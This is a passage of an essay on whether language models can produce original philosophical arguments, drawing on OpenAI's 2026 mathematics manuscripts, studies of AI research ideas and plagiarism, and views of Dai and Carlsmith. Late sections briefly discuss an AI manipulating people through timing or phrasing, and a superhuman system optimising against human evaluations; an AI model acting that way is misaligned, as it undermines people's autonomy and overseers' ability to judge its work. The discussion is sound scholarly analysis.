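Even if no later texts had leaked into a model's training data and the model was strong enough to do philosophy, researchers could still give the answer away by how they asked the question. "Can someone have a justified true belief without knowing it to be true?" contains much of Gettier's discovery, because the model can infer from it which definition to attack and where. "What is knowledge?" gives much less away, but a model could answer it in many sensible ways without raising Gettier's problem.

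Russell's clock might be a good test for a model whose training text ends in 1930, because Russell published it later but built it from two older ideas, the saying about stopped clocks and Plato's distinction between knowledge and true opinion. The model would have to connect them. Researchers could start by asking whether true opinion is enough for knowledge, then add hints one at a time, first that luck might matter, then that an instrument might be involved, and finally that the instrument might be a clock. The number of hints the model needed would be more informative than a pass or fail. If it needed the last hint, the researchers would deserve most of the credit for the argument.

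Knowing the later history also makes a good answer easier to spot. If the model wrote 10,000 answers and one mentioned a stopped clock, a researcher who had read Russell would find it with a simple search. A philosopher in 1930 would have had to recognize its value among the other 9,999. Researchers could test whether the model can do this by having it choose its ten best answers before they read any of them. They could also give the full set of answers to judges who didn't know which later idea the test was about.

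Nobody appears to have reported a model trained only on texts from before a certain date producing a philosophical argument first published after that date. Such an argument would be new to the model but not historically new, because a person would already have published it.

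## What mathematics and the sciences show by comparison

A correct solution to an unsolved mathematical problem must be new, because otherwise the problem would already be solved. But a good argument about free will may well be centuries old even though the question is still open, because philosophers can publish good arguments on a question for a very long time without settling it. Mathematics is therefore a better place than philosophy to test the claim that language models can only repeat what they have read.

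### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that one of its unreleased models had largely written. They fall into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and other proofs of it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model produced work that OpenAI considered worth publishing on about 9% of them. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

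One manuscript claims that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. This result is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, which is the conjecture that all the function's important zeros have a real part of exactly one half. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out that mathematicians had not yet confirmed the result.

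About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release of 700 AI mathematics papers come with a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also undermined the other two, and it revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs not checked in Lean.

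Opinions on novelty and importance were mixed. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory and found only seven notable and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some researchers told The Verge that other people had already done some of the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Buzzard's count comes from one person in one field, and nobody seems to have counted how many results repeated earlier work.

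Other mathematicians suggested that the model had posed some of the problems itself, a possibility OpenAI had not advertised. Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that these mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae says OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model contributed new questions as well as new proofs, and the ability to pose new questions may be the more interesting one for philosophy.

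Many readers found the manuscripts very hard to follow. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who called the results "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", though she thought there was a lot to learn from them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said he would have binned it if he had received it as a journal editor.

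It is also hard to tell how much people contributed, and even a proof that is certainly new can leave a dispute about whose ideas are in it. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it did not publish the prompts. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. A month earlier, two mathematicians had accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas in its solution to a different famous problem, which OpenAI denies.

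### The Erdős problems that already had solutions

A year before the release, OpenAI researchers had announced mathematical results that they thought were new but were already known. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made partial progress on another 11.

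Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

The mistake was about the state of the literature, and no one has reported an error in the solutions themselves. It was easy to make because readers can take a problem's status on a website for a fact about mathematics. The episode also shows that a model can be very useful in searching for prior sources. GPT-5 found papers that a specialist who maintains a list of these problems did not know about, much as Deep Research led Quiggin to Good's argument about the ravens.

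Not every later claim repeats this mistake. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many people had worked on this conjecture, so a published answer would have been much harder to overlook than the answer to an obscure question on Bloom's list. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* cites the earlier embarrassment as a reason for scrutiny. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the disproof has since inspired further work.

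### What a proof check settles

Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps and the accepted axioms and definitions. If the check succeeds, readers have very strong reason to believe the formal statement is a theorem, even if none of them understands the proof.

Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. Suppose someone asks a model to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a problem that has been open for nearly 300 years. Whoever translates the claim into Lean accidentally leaves out the requirement that the two numbers be prime. The model then proves that every such number is the sum of two whole numbers, which is trivial, and Lean accepts the proof because it is correct.

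A check also does not show that a result is new or matters to anyone. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) notes this limitation too. Lean would accept a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, for example. Showing that a checked proof is new requires evidence that the problem was unsolved, and the strength of that evidence varies a great deal. Thousands of mathematicians would have heard if anyone had already shown that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. But when a model invents a narrow question and answers it, the absence of a known answer is much weaker evidence, because an equivalent result may exist in a paper that uses different terms.

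When no formal proof exists, mathematics looks a little more like philosophy. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on the ten research-level problems of the First Proof challenge. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish for these problems without expert review. But expert reviewers usually end up agreeing. If a referee points to a sign error, the author will normally accept that the proof needs repair. Philosophical disputes are harder to settle because an author may keep defending a premise for decades after other philosophers reject it.

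### Research ideas before and after the work

Experiments on ideas for AI research are closer to the situation in philosophy, because they rely on people's ratings of novelty. The best-known one used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what models can do. In it, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to write one idea each for a project on prompting. The model produced ideas on the same topics. A program then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 experts wrote 298 reviews of them without knowing their source.

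On a scale from 1 to 10, the human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty and the AI ideas 5.64. When one of the researchers picked the best AI ideas by hand, the average rose to 5.81. Both differences from the human average were statistically significant.

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers agreed only slightly more often than chance. When Si and colleagues used half the reviews to sort ideas into the top and bottom quarters, the other half matched that sorting 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model had written 4,000 preliminary ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them were not duplicates.

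The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), is more informative. It randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out their ideas and wrote short papers on the results. Fifty-eight experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing which ideas came from the model.

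| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up lower on every measure, but with only 43 projects, those final differences were not significant. The study therefore gives good evidence that the AI ideas had looked better than they were, but it does not establish that they were worse than the human ideas.

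The drop in effectiveness scores is easy to understand, because reviewers of a proposal can only guess whether a method will work. The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, since running an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is. Perhaps the second group of reviewers understood the method better once somebody had built it, or perhaps they were disappointed by the results and lowered all their scores. We can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right. The human ideas' novelty scores held steady even though their overall score fell, which counts slightly against the second explanation. But their effectiveness scores held steady too, so the reviewers had less reason to be disappointed.

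Gupta and Pruthi (2025) tested novelty more directly in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*. They gave a different group of 13 experts 50 AI-generated research documents and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the sources. Thirty-six were new proposals from the system used in the 2024 study, four were examples that the earlier researchers had published, and ten were papers by another system. The experts scored a document 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and 4 if a large part of the method came from two or three earlier works without credit.

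The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents a 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of these cases, or 24% of the 50 documents. Two of the four published examples from the 2024 study were among them. One proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which corresponded to what an earlier paper had called a "weighted adjacency matrix". That paper's authors agreed that the method was theirs. The reviewers in 2024 had not identified the source, although 80 of their 298 reviews linked to earlier papers as evidence against an idea's novelty.

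Experts told to find plagiarism may see too much of it, and in four cases the source papers' authors lowered the score by two points or more. More seriously, the experts did not search human proposals with the same suspicion. Some of those would surely have had close predecessors too, so the 24% shows that asking reviewers how novel an idea seems can miss a good deal of borrowing, but not that the model borrowed more than people do.

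In a separate test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked proposals that a model had deliberately copied from published papers. It recognised 88.8% of the copies when given the source, but only 51.3% when it had to find the source through an academic search engine. The plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave it.

These results are a reason to be careful with the ratings in which philosophers scored GPT-4.5 slightly above professors for originality. Much like the 2024 reviewers, those philosophers read a short text and gave their impression of it. Nobody told them to look for sources or spent a hundred hours checking whether the ideas held up.

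### Carrying out a philosophical argument

Philosophers have to develop an argument, though they don't run it as a program. Someone has to state its premises exactly, apply them to cases the author did not mention, and answer objections. A claim can lose its novelty in the process.

Suppose a model proposes that a gift is generous only if the giver would rather have kept it. A reader might find this fresh and give it a high score. Then someone trying to defend it thinks of a grandmother who loves giving away her savings and would be miserable if she had to keep them. On the model's definition, she isn't generous. The defender could accept this conclusion, which few people would believe, or revise the definition so that a generous giver only has to give up something valuable. The revised version is more plausible, but it loses what made the proposal interesting and is much closer to what everybody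 already thought.

Researchers could copy the design of the follow-up study by giving philosophers unsigned arguments from people and models, paying them to develop each one into a short paper, and asking other philosophers to score the arguments before and after. It would be difficult to keep the developers' own ideas out. Si and colleagues allowed changes to experimental details but not to the proposed method, and they dropped one project because the idea was so vague that the participant had to fill in the method. This distinction is harder to make in philosophy, where a new reply to an objection may be a detail or the best idea in the paper.

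Surviving objections is useful evidence only if capable people have tried to refute the argument, because an argument that nobody reads survives indefinitely. Survival is also evidence of quality rather than novelty, since an old argument may survive because it is good.

Another sign of success is that other philosophers use the argument in their own work. This takes years and depends on circumstances, as the different receptions of Russell's clock and Gettier's cases show. For machine-written arguments, it would also depend on whether philosophers were willing to read them. Even wide use wouldn't prove that an argument is original, because people can take up an old idea from a new source without knowing its history. Checking whether philosophers use an argument can therefore supplement a search for its predecessors but can't replace it.

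### What carries over to philosophy

If even a few of the formally proved results answer questions that were open, then language models can produce arguments that nobody had produced before, because a proof is an argument. The model may well have combined known techniques, as most mathematicians do, but a sceptic can no longer reasonably say that the design of language models prevents them from producing any new arguments.

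Some philosophical questions are also close enough to mathematics for AI's success there to carry over fairly directly. Weinberg's examples include whether an argument is valid, whether a principle is compatible with a particular judgement, and what follows from a belief. He adds that most solutions philosophers offer depend on stated or unstated "if" clauses, and he expects AI systems to be good at that sort of reasoning.

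The main obstacle is that philosophy mostly lacks a check that separates good results from bad ones. OpenAI could give a model 4,000 problems because it could tell when one had been solved. If it had asked for 4,000 arguments about free will, it would have received 4,000 plausible essays and had no comparable way to choose among them. Models are not yet obvious replacements for human judges, either. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research in which machine-written reviews of papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews.

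| Kind of work | How people find out whether it succeeds | How people find out whether it is new |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a formal proof | A program checks every step, and experts check the statement | They establish that the problem was unsolved |
| Other mathematics | Experts read the proof and usually come to agree | They establish that the problem was unsolved |
| AI research ideas | Someone runs the experiment | They search for earlier methods |
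| Decision theory | A program or an expert checks the derivation, and philosophers debate the principles | They search for earlier results |
| Ethics and most other philosophy | Philosophers debate the argument, often without agreeing | They search for earlier arguments |

Unreadable writing is also a much bigger problem in philosophy than in mathematics. If Lean accepts a proof that no human can follow, mathematicians still learn that the theorem is true and can build on it. But a philosophical argument that nobody can follow gives people no reason to change their minds. A model that worked the way OpenAI's apparently does could be very inventive and still contribute little to philosophy until somebody rewrote its output so that people could follow it.

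Decision theory, which studies how people should choose when they are unsure what will happen, lies between the two subjects. One rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between what you get and the best you could have got. Suppose you are planning a day out, and the numbers measure how much you would enjoy each option.

| Option | If it is sunny | If it rains |
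|---|---|---|
| Picnic | 10 | 0 |
| Museum | 4 | 5 |
| Cinema | 0 | 9 |

If the cinema is closed, the picnic's worst regret is 5 (when it rains) and the museum's is 6 (when it is sunny), so the rule recommends the picnic. If the cinema is open, the best you can do in the rain rises to 9. The picnic's worst regret is now 9, the museum's is still 6 and the cinema's is 10, so the rule recommends the museum. Opening the cinema makes you switch from the picnic to the museum, although you don't go to the cinema.

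This feature of the rule has long been known, but a model could look for unknown ones by trying thousands of rules on thousands of small tables. A program could confirm every counterexample the model found, and specialists could then search the literature for each. But the program could not confirm that a sensible person would never switch in this way. Some people think the switch shows that the rule is irrational, while others reply that a new option changes what you might regret.

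## Whether originality and insight can be tested as separate skills

A model that tried thousands of decision rules on thousands of tables might find a new counterexample without being able to tell whether it mattered, while a good referee who would never have found it might see its importance at once. If producing new arguments is a different skill from judging them, knowing the literature or writing clearly, researchers need to test it separately, because high scores on the other skills are weak evidence of a model's originality.

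### What separate skills would look like

To test whether producing and judging arguments are separate skills, researchers could look for systems that produce arguments well but judge them badly, and for others that do the reverse. They would need to find both kinds, because if every model judged arguments better than it produced them, producing could just be a harder version of the same skill. Many people can juggle three balls but not five, for example, and hardly anyone can do the reverse, as one would expect if five were simply harder. But a difference in difficulty would not explain a model that wrote excellent new arguments and could not tell them from its bad ones.

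Another approach is to score many systems on both skills and calculate the correlation, which is 1 if the scores rise exactly in step and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship. A weak correlation suggests separate skills, but unreliable scoring can produce one too. A standard formula gives the size of this effect:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

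Reliability here means how well the scores from one panel of judges correlate with those from a similar panel. Suppose originality and judgement are almost the same skill, with a true correlation of 0.9. If the originality scores have a reliability of only 0.3 and the judgement scores 0.8, the measured correlation should be 0.9 × √(0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.44. Researchers might then conclude that originality and judgement are separate skills when they are almost the same.

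Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, treating originality and insight as one skill because scores for both rise together. Models from 2026 are better at nearly everything than models from 2020, so across all of them the scores would rise together even if the skills were unrelated, just as shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age among schoolchildren. Comparing models of about the same overall ability would be fairer.

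### The evidence so far

The clearest examples come from people. In 2024, AI Impacts ran a competition for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy, and published the judges' comments in *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. One judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, found an essay by Thane Ruthenis full of interesting ideas but "lacking in analysis and scholarship". Nguyen found Rudolf Laine's essay careful enough to make its author easy to trust, but saw no "big original idea" in it. Ruthenis won $6,000 and Laine $7,000.

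These two essays show opposite patterns, but they are weak evidence. An essay that was neither original nor careful would not have won a top prize, so the two qualities will seem to trade off among the winners even if they are unrelated across all 90 entries. Either author might also have written a different kind of essay on another occasion.

The results for language models are no firmer. Their essays on car-free cities were more coherent than students' but made more common claims. In the "AI philosopher" experiment, the lowest-graded model had more varied ideas than the highest-graded one. This suggests that better reasoning on paper does not always come with more varied ideas, though a varied set of ideas may contain no new ones.

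Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, gave a better-known example of uneven ability in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?* credits him with long-standing contributions to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. Dai pointed out that image generators could make impressive landscapes while giving people six fingers. A human artist who painted such landscapes would not draw hands that badly. Machines can therefore have one skill without another that usually accompanies it in people, so a model's clear prose may not predict its originality as well as a student's would.

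Dai later added a case in which AI was better at making something than at judging it. Image generators had become much better at drawing hands, but leading models still could not count the fingers in a picture. When shown a picture with eight fingers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered ten, and ChatGPT 4o answered twelve. Those models are now old, and the programs that drew the hands were not necessarily the ones that miscounted the fingers. The example shows what creating without recognising might look like, but it doesn't show that any model does this in philosophy.

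### Generating and judging

Some people would deny that producing arguments and judging them can be separate skills. Someone who produces a good argument has usually rejected several bad ones first. For example, a philosopher looking for a counterexample to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief might begin with someone who correctly guesses a coin toss. The philosopher has to notice that this person's belief isn't justified before looking for a better case.

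Dai gives a more detailed account of the connection in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). He divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- **A.** A person proposes new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- **B.** They evaluate the ones they have.
- **C.** What they have considered so far changes something in them, which alters how they do A and B in future.

After reading Gettier, philosophers were quicker to doubt definitions of knowledge and quicker to invent counterexamples to them, such as the fake-barn case, so one experience made them better at both judging arguments and producing them.

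That is a good reason to expect the two skills to develop together, but they could still be distinct. Running and swimming both depend on fitness, yet a coach can time them separately. A system can also produce arguments while a person or another system judges them, much as Bennett Miller chose 20 pictures from 100,000. The objection does show that a finished argument is poor evidence about the skill of producing arguments, apart from the skill of judging them.

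A related objection is that recognising insight itself requires insight. Russell's example of the stopped clock was in print for 15 years before Gettier's paper, but its many readers did not use it to refute the three-part definition of knowledge.

The two sisters who disagreed about their café, however, immediately saw the point of their friend's distinction, although neither had thought of it. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog claims in *Can AI do philosophy?* that this is normal. For example, it is easier to recognize that Derek Parfit, an influential British moral philosopher, did very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level.

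The two examples are compatible, because the friend said what the distinction was for and Russell did not say what his clock could refute. Readers can often recognise an insight that a writer spells out, but they have to supply part of it themselves when the writer only hints at it. A judge's ability to recognise good arguments therefore depends on how well the writer explains them, and a model that writes badly could score lower for insight than it deserves.

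Readers can also mistake agreeing with an argument for recognising that it is good. Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous, warns authors about nodding along to a machine's text, and a tired judge may do the same. Researchers could check for this by giving judges some good arguments and some copies with a subtle flaw added. Judges who approved of both equally often would be showing little ability to tell them apart.

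#### How far recognition can go

If people can judge philosophy that is somewhat better than their own, they might be able to use this ability to improve AI systems in stages. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" in which human philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and developers use the grades to improve the systems. The improved systems then grade the next generation, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that at some level the graders may no longer recognise work better than their own. The ladder might also produce two equally skilful philosophers, a Kantian and a utilitarian, who never agree.

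Dai raises a different worry in a comment on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, writing that human evaluations do not seem safe when a superhuman system is optimising against them. Even a system that did not intend to deceive would cause trouble if it produced too many arguments, as a flood of unoriginal papers would for a journal. Judges have to be better when a smaller share of the arguments they assess are good.

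Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan by Carl Shulman that would avoid relying on philosophers' grades. Developers would build several AI systems with different habits of reasoning, for example giving different weights to intuition and simplicity. They would find out which habits worked best in mathematics, science and forecasting, where people can check the answers, and then trust the system with those habits on philosophical questions. The plan assumes that good judgement in checkable subjects carries over to philosophy. It could fail, as the blogger notes, if being right about ethics depends on starting from the right intuitions, because a system could be excellent at forecasting without having them.

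### What an insight score would measure

When judges rate insight from 1 to 5, their scores may mostly reflect their own tastes. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* imagines two answers an AI could give to the question of how to know whether something is true. One is in the style of Jacques Derrida, a French philosopher who wrote about the instability of meaning, and the other recommends evidence and logic. Analytic philosophers, who dominate English-speaking departments, would call the Derridean answer bad philosophy. Some phenomenologists, who study the structure of experience, would say the same of the other answer. Judges from a single tradition might therefore agree closely only because they share the same taste.

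The judges of the AI Impacts competition were philosophers and AI researchers. All three who commented on Ruthenis's essay admired parts of it, but they had discussed the entries with each other, so their agreement counts for less than if they had scored separately. One of them, the Oxford philosopher Bradford Saad, said he had already seen many of the essay's interesting ideas in the writings of the Rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning and AI. He thought a philosopher who did not know those writings would significantly overestimate the essay's originality.

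Insight also depends on what the reader already knows. Steup's distinction between lucky guesses and lucky truths can help a student who is puzzled by Gettier's cases, but a professor who has taught it for ten years learns nothing from it. One could define insight as a text's power to explain something or as what a reader gains from the text. For testing, it seems best to combine these and ask how much a text helps a particular kind of reader. Steup's distinction would then be insightful for people who know Gettier's cases but do not see what they have in common.

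Researchers could measure that gain directly by giving one group of students Steup's distinction and a similar group another counterexample of about the same length, then showing both groups new cases. In one, a doctor correctly diagnoses a patient from a scan of someone else with the same illness. In another, a quiz contestant gets an answer right by tossing a coin. The students would say whether each person has knowledge, explain why, and invent a case of their own. If the students who read Steup explained the new cases better, his text gave them something they could use, but if they only rated it as more profound, it may have given them only a feeling of insight.

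#### Whether a system needs understanding

A random program that happened to print Steup's distinction would help students just as much, but it would not produce a second good distinction by chance when a student asked a follow-up question. A system that regularly helps people with unfamiliar cases must at least track what makes the cases similar, and whether that counts as understanding is partly a dispute about words.

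Bentham's Bulldog considers a more specific worry, that some problems may require consciousness. A system that cannot feel pain, for example, might be unable to see why pain is bad. The blogger replies that models pick up human intuitions from their training text, and that current models agree that pointless intense pain is bad. This explains how a model can reach familiar verdicts about pain, but it explains less well how a model without feelings could notice something about pain that no person has described. If the worry is right, models should score worse for insight about experience than for insight about, say, causation, and researchers could test this.

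Laas asks whether it matters who or what supplied an answer if the person who asked is satisfied with it. He cites Jessica Hullman's view that understanding can't be separated from solutions, because people need it to connect a new solution with what they already know and to take responsibility for using it. If nobody understands how an AI-discovered cancer treatment works, patients have no one to turn to when something goes wrong. This supports measuring insight by what readers can do after reading an argument, since a philosophical solution achieves little if they can't explain or apply it.

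### Posing problems

The tests so far start with a question that somebody has already asked. Laas disputes the idea that philosophy consists of answering questions. He discusses a book by Louis Vervoort, who thinks that philosophers should map the existing solutions to a problem and then look for a consistent theory that solves as many related problems as possible. An account of causation, for example, should fit both science and the belief that people are responsible for what they freely choose. Vervoort thinks language models already do the mapping very well and expects them to take over more and more of the theory-building.

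Laas replies that philosophers have also created problems and ways of understanding the world. Socrates bothered people in the marketplace to make them question what they thought they knew, and one can see Hegel's dialectic as a different way of understanding the world. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis similarly describes philosophical reasoning as the ability to find valid ways of dividing a subject into parts. Physicists can mostly ignore economics because earlier thinkers drew useful boundaries around physics.

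Laas accepts that models may be able to pose problems and offer ways of seeing within the limits of their training text. He leaves open whether they could produce something that nobody could derive from that text, such as a new philosophical school. But "derive" is ambiguous. If it includes recombining ideas over many steps, then Gettier's argument was probably derivable from books available in 1962, as was much of the best philosophy from the books that preceded it. If it only means restating what the books say, models already do more than that.

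A school also needs followers, so no test of a single text could show that a model had founded one. Posing a problem is easier to test. Researchers could give a model and several philosophers the main papers in a stalled debate and ask each for one question that the authors should have asked. Specialists could then spend a week on each question, without knowing its source, and report whether it had changed how they saw the debate. As Laas says, models can produce many new questions, but people decide which are philosophical.

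### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, published *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* in a personal capacity on 29 January 2026. By human-like philosophy he means philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, which he doesn't assume is objectively correct. He suspects that, especially in ethics, the right way to reason may depend partly on human psychology, so teaching it to an AI could be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them mathematics.

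Carlsmith is interested in philosophy mainly as a way of extending concepts to new cases. People learn a word such as "knowledge" from ordinary examples and are less sure how to apply it when they meet a Gettier case. They compare their judgements about cases with general principles and revise both until they fit. AI systems will have to extend human concepts too, because a world with advanced AI will be full of unfamiliar situations.

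In many of these situations, a well-behaved AI could ask people what to do. Carlsmith's main example of a situation where it couldn't is manipulation. A highly capable AI might be able to predict exactly how a person will respond to anything it might say, so even an AI that wants to respect people's autonomy would constantly have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. The situation might be too complicated to explain, or there might not be time. Asking could also be manipulative if the AI knows that one phrasing will get a "yes" and another a "no".

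Carlsmith thinks some parts of AI safety don't depend on sophisticated philosophy, such as seeing that an AI should not kill everyone. He also separates the ability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the ability by default, though perhaps later than people would like. He is more worried about disposition, because an AI could know exactly how people would extend their idea of manipulation and still act on a different one.

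Originality has a fairly small place in Carlsmith's account. He mentions creativity as one of several related abilities worth training, along with mathematical reasoning, the calibration of good forecasters and sensitivity to language. He would rather collect examples of people extending a concept to a live case than the theoretical arguments found in most academic papers. He also wants humans to judge reasoning that no human could have produced, so he relies on the same gap between recognising and producing good reasoning as Bentham's Bulldog.

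But extending a concept can require something new. Suppose an AI tutor predicts that a girl will give up mathematics if she learns her poor test result on Friday, but will keep going if she learns it on Monday, so it waits until Monday. The tutor hasn't lied to her or used emotional language to sway her, so some familiar signs of manipulation are missing. To decide whether waiting was wrong, someone might have to distinguish choosing a time when she can think clearly from choosing a time because it produces the desired result. The tutor would have to make this distinction by Friday, before deciding whether to wait. The distinction, or at least this use of it, is new, though it need not amount to a new theory of manipulation.

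### Whether moral progress needs new arguments

Many moral improvements may not need an original argument. A person who comes to think that eating meat is wrong has usually started to give more weight to an old argument about animal suffering. If people already have the right arguments but misjudge them, a system that only assessed arguments could do a lot of good, for example by showing people that they accept a principle in one case and ignore it in another.

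An assessor can't help in the same way if all the available positions are wrong. It can usefully reject them, but somebody still has to think of a better one. Dai's work suggests that this limitation is serious. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he considers building only the part that evaluates arguments and then searching for whatever it scores highest. He thinks this has some chance of working well, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of avoiding disaster while leaving out how a thinker proposes ideas and is changed by past ones.

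In 2019 he thought that machine learning would struggle to capture how people propose ideas because there was too little training data. That reason is weaker now that models readily propose philosophical arguments, even if many of them are alike. His worry that some of what happens in a human thinker can't be observed still applies.

A commenter on that post suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking whether they agreed with each other and with careful human reasoning. Dai answered that there might be whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has noticed, so nobody would think to test the models on them. This is a strong reason to care about originality, because a model that can only assess reasoning is limited to the questions people give it.

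Elsewhere Dai suggests that agreement about values seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, a method of reflection so convincing that everyone eventually accepts it. This would be the most ambitious kind of new argument. The standard may be too high, since no philosophical argument has ever convinced everyone, and people have often made moral progress while disagreeing about method.

Dai also disagrees with Carlsmith about how difficult the project is. In his comment on Carlsmith's essay, he says that AI systems could look philosophically competent without having learned all the important parts of human philosophy. He adds that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much philosophers disagree, so developers face an unattractive choice between imposing one tradition on everyone and copying all of them.

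These arguments suggest that which skill matters more depends on the purpose. For the tutor's decision, sound judgement is more urgent than originality, because an original but mistaken idea about manipulation could do harm before anyone noticed. For a problem nobody has identified, good judgement without originality would be of little use. Originality and judgement could come from different systems. A commenter on Dai's *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* proposed that some systems might do philosophical research while others followed instructions without attempting philosophy. Developers could then tolerate wild ideas from a research system, as long as people or other systems assessed them soundly before anyone acted on them.

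### A staged test of 100 arguments

Suppose researchers want to know how good a model is at producing arguments that are both new and insightful. They collect 50 arguments from the model and 50 from professional philosophers, each under 500 words, on the same ten questions. They pay the philosophers well and let them choose their questions, since they may not otherwise submit their best work. An editor then gives all 100 arguments the same format. The arguments go through five stages.

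1. **Blind judging.** Three specialists read each argument without knowing who wrote it. They reject any that are unintelligible, pointless or already familiar to them. The argument about free acts and the zip fastener would go out here.
2. **Prior-source search.** Two people look for earlier versions of each remaining argument. Quiggin's objection about the raven and the shoe might impress the judges, but a search would find I. J. Good's version from the 1960s.
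3. **Validity check.** A logician writes out the premises and checks whether the conclusion follows. If an argument claims only to make its conclusion likely, specialists judge whether the premises support it.
4. **Defence under objection.** A critic raises three objections, and whoever produced the argument replies. The definition of generosity that failed for the happy grandmother would go out here if its defender could save it only by turning it into a commonplace.
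5. **Insight score.** Suitable readers study each surviving argument and then try new cases, as in the test of Steup's distinction. Arguments that don't help them fail.

The results below are invented.

| Stage | What it removes | What the score mainly measures | Model's arguments left | Philosophers' arguments left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 50 | 50 |
| Blind judging | Unclear, pointless or well-known arguments | Clear writing and promise at first sight | 30 | 28 |
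| Prior-source search | Old arguments that the judges did not know | Historical novelty | 12 | 16 |
| Validity check | Arguments whose premises do not support the conclusion | Logical skill | 10 | 13 |
| Defence | Arguments that collapse or become familiar | Judging and developing an argument | 4 | 8 |
| Insight score | Arguments that don't help readers with new cases | Explanatory value | 2 | 4 |

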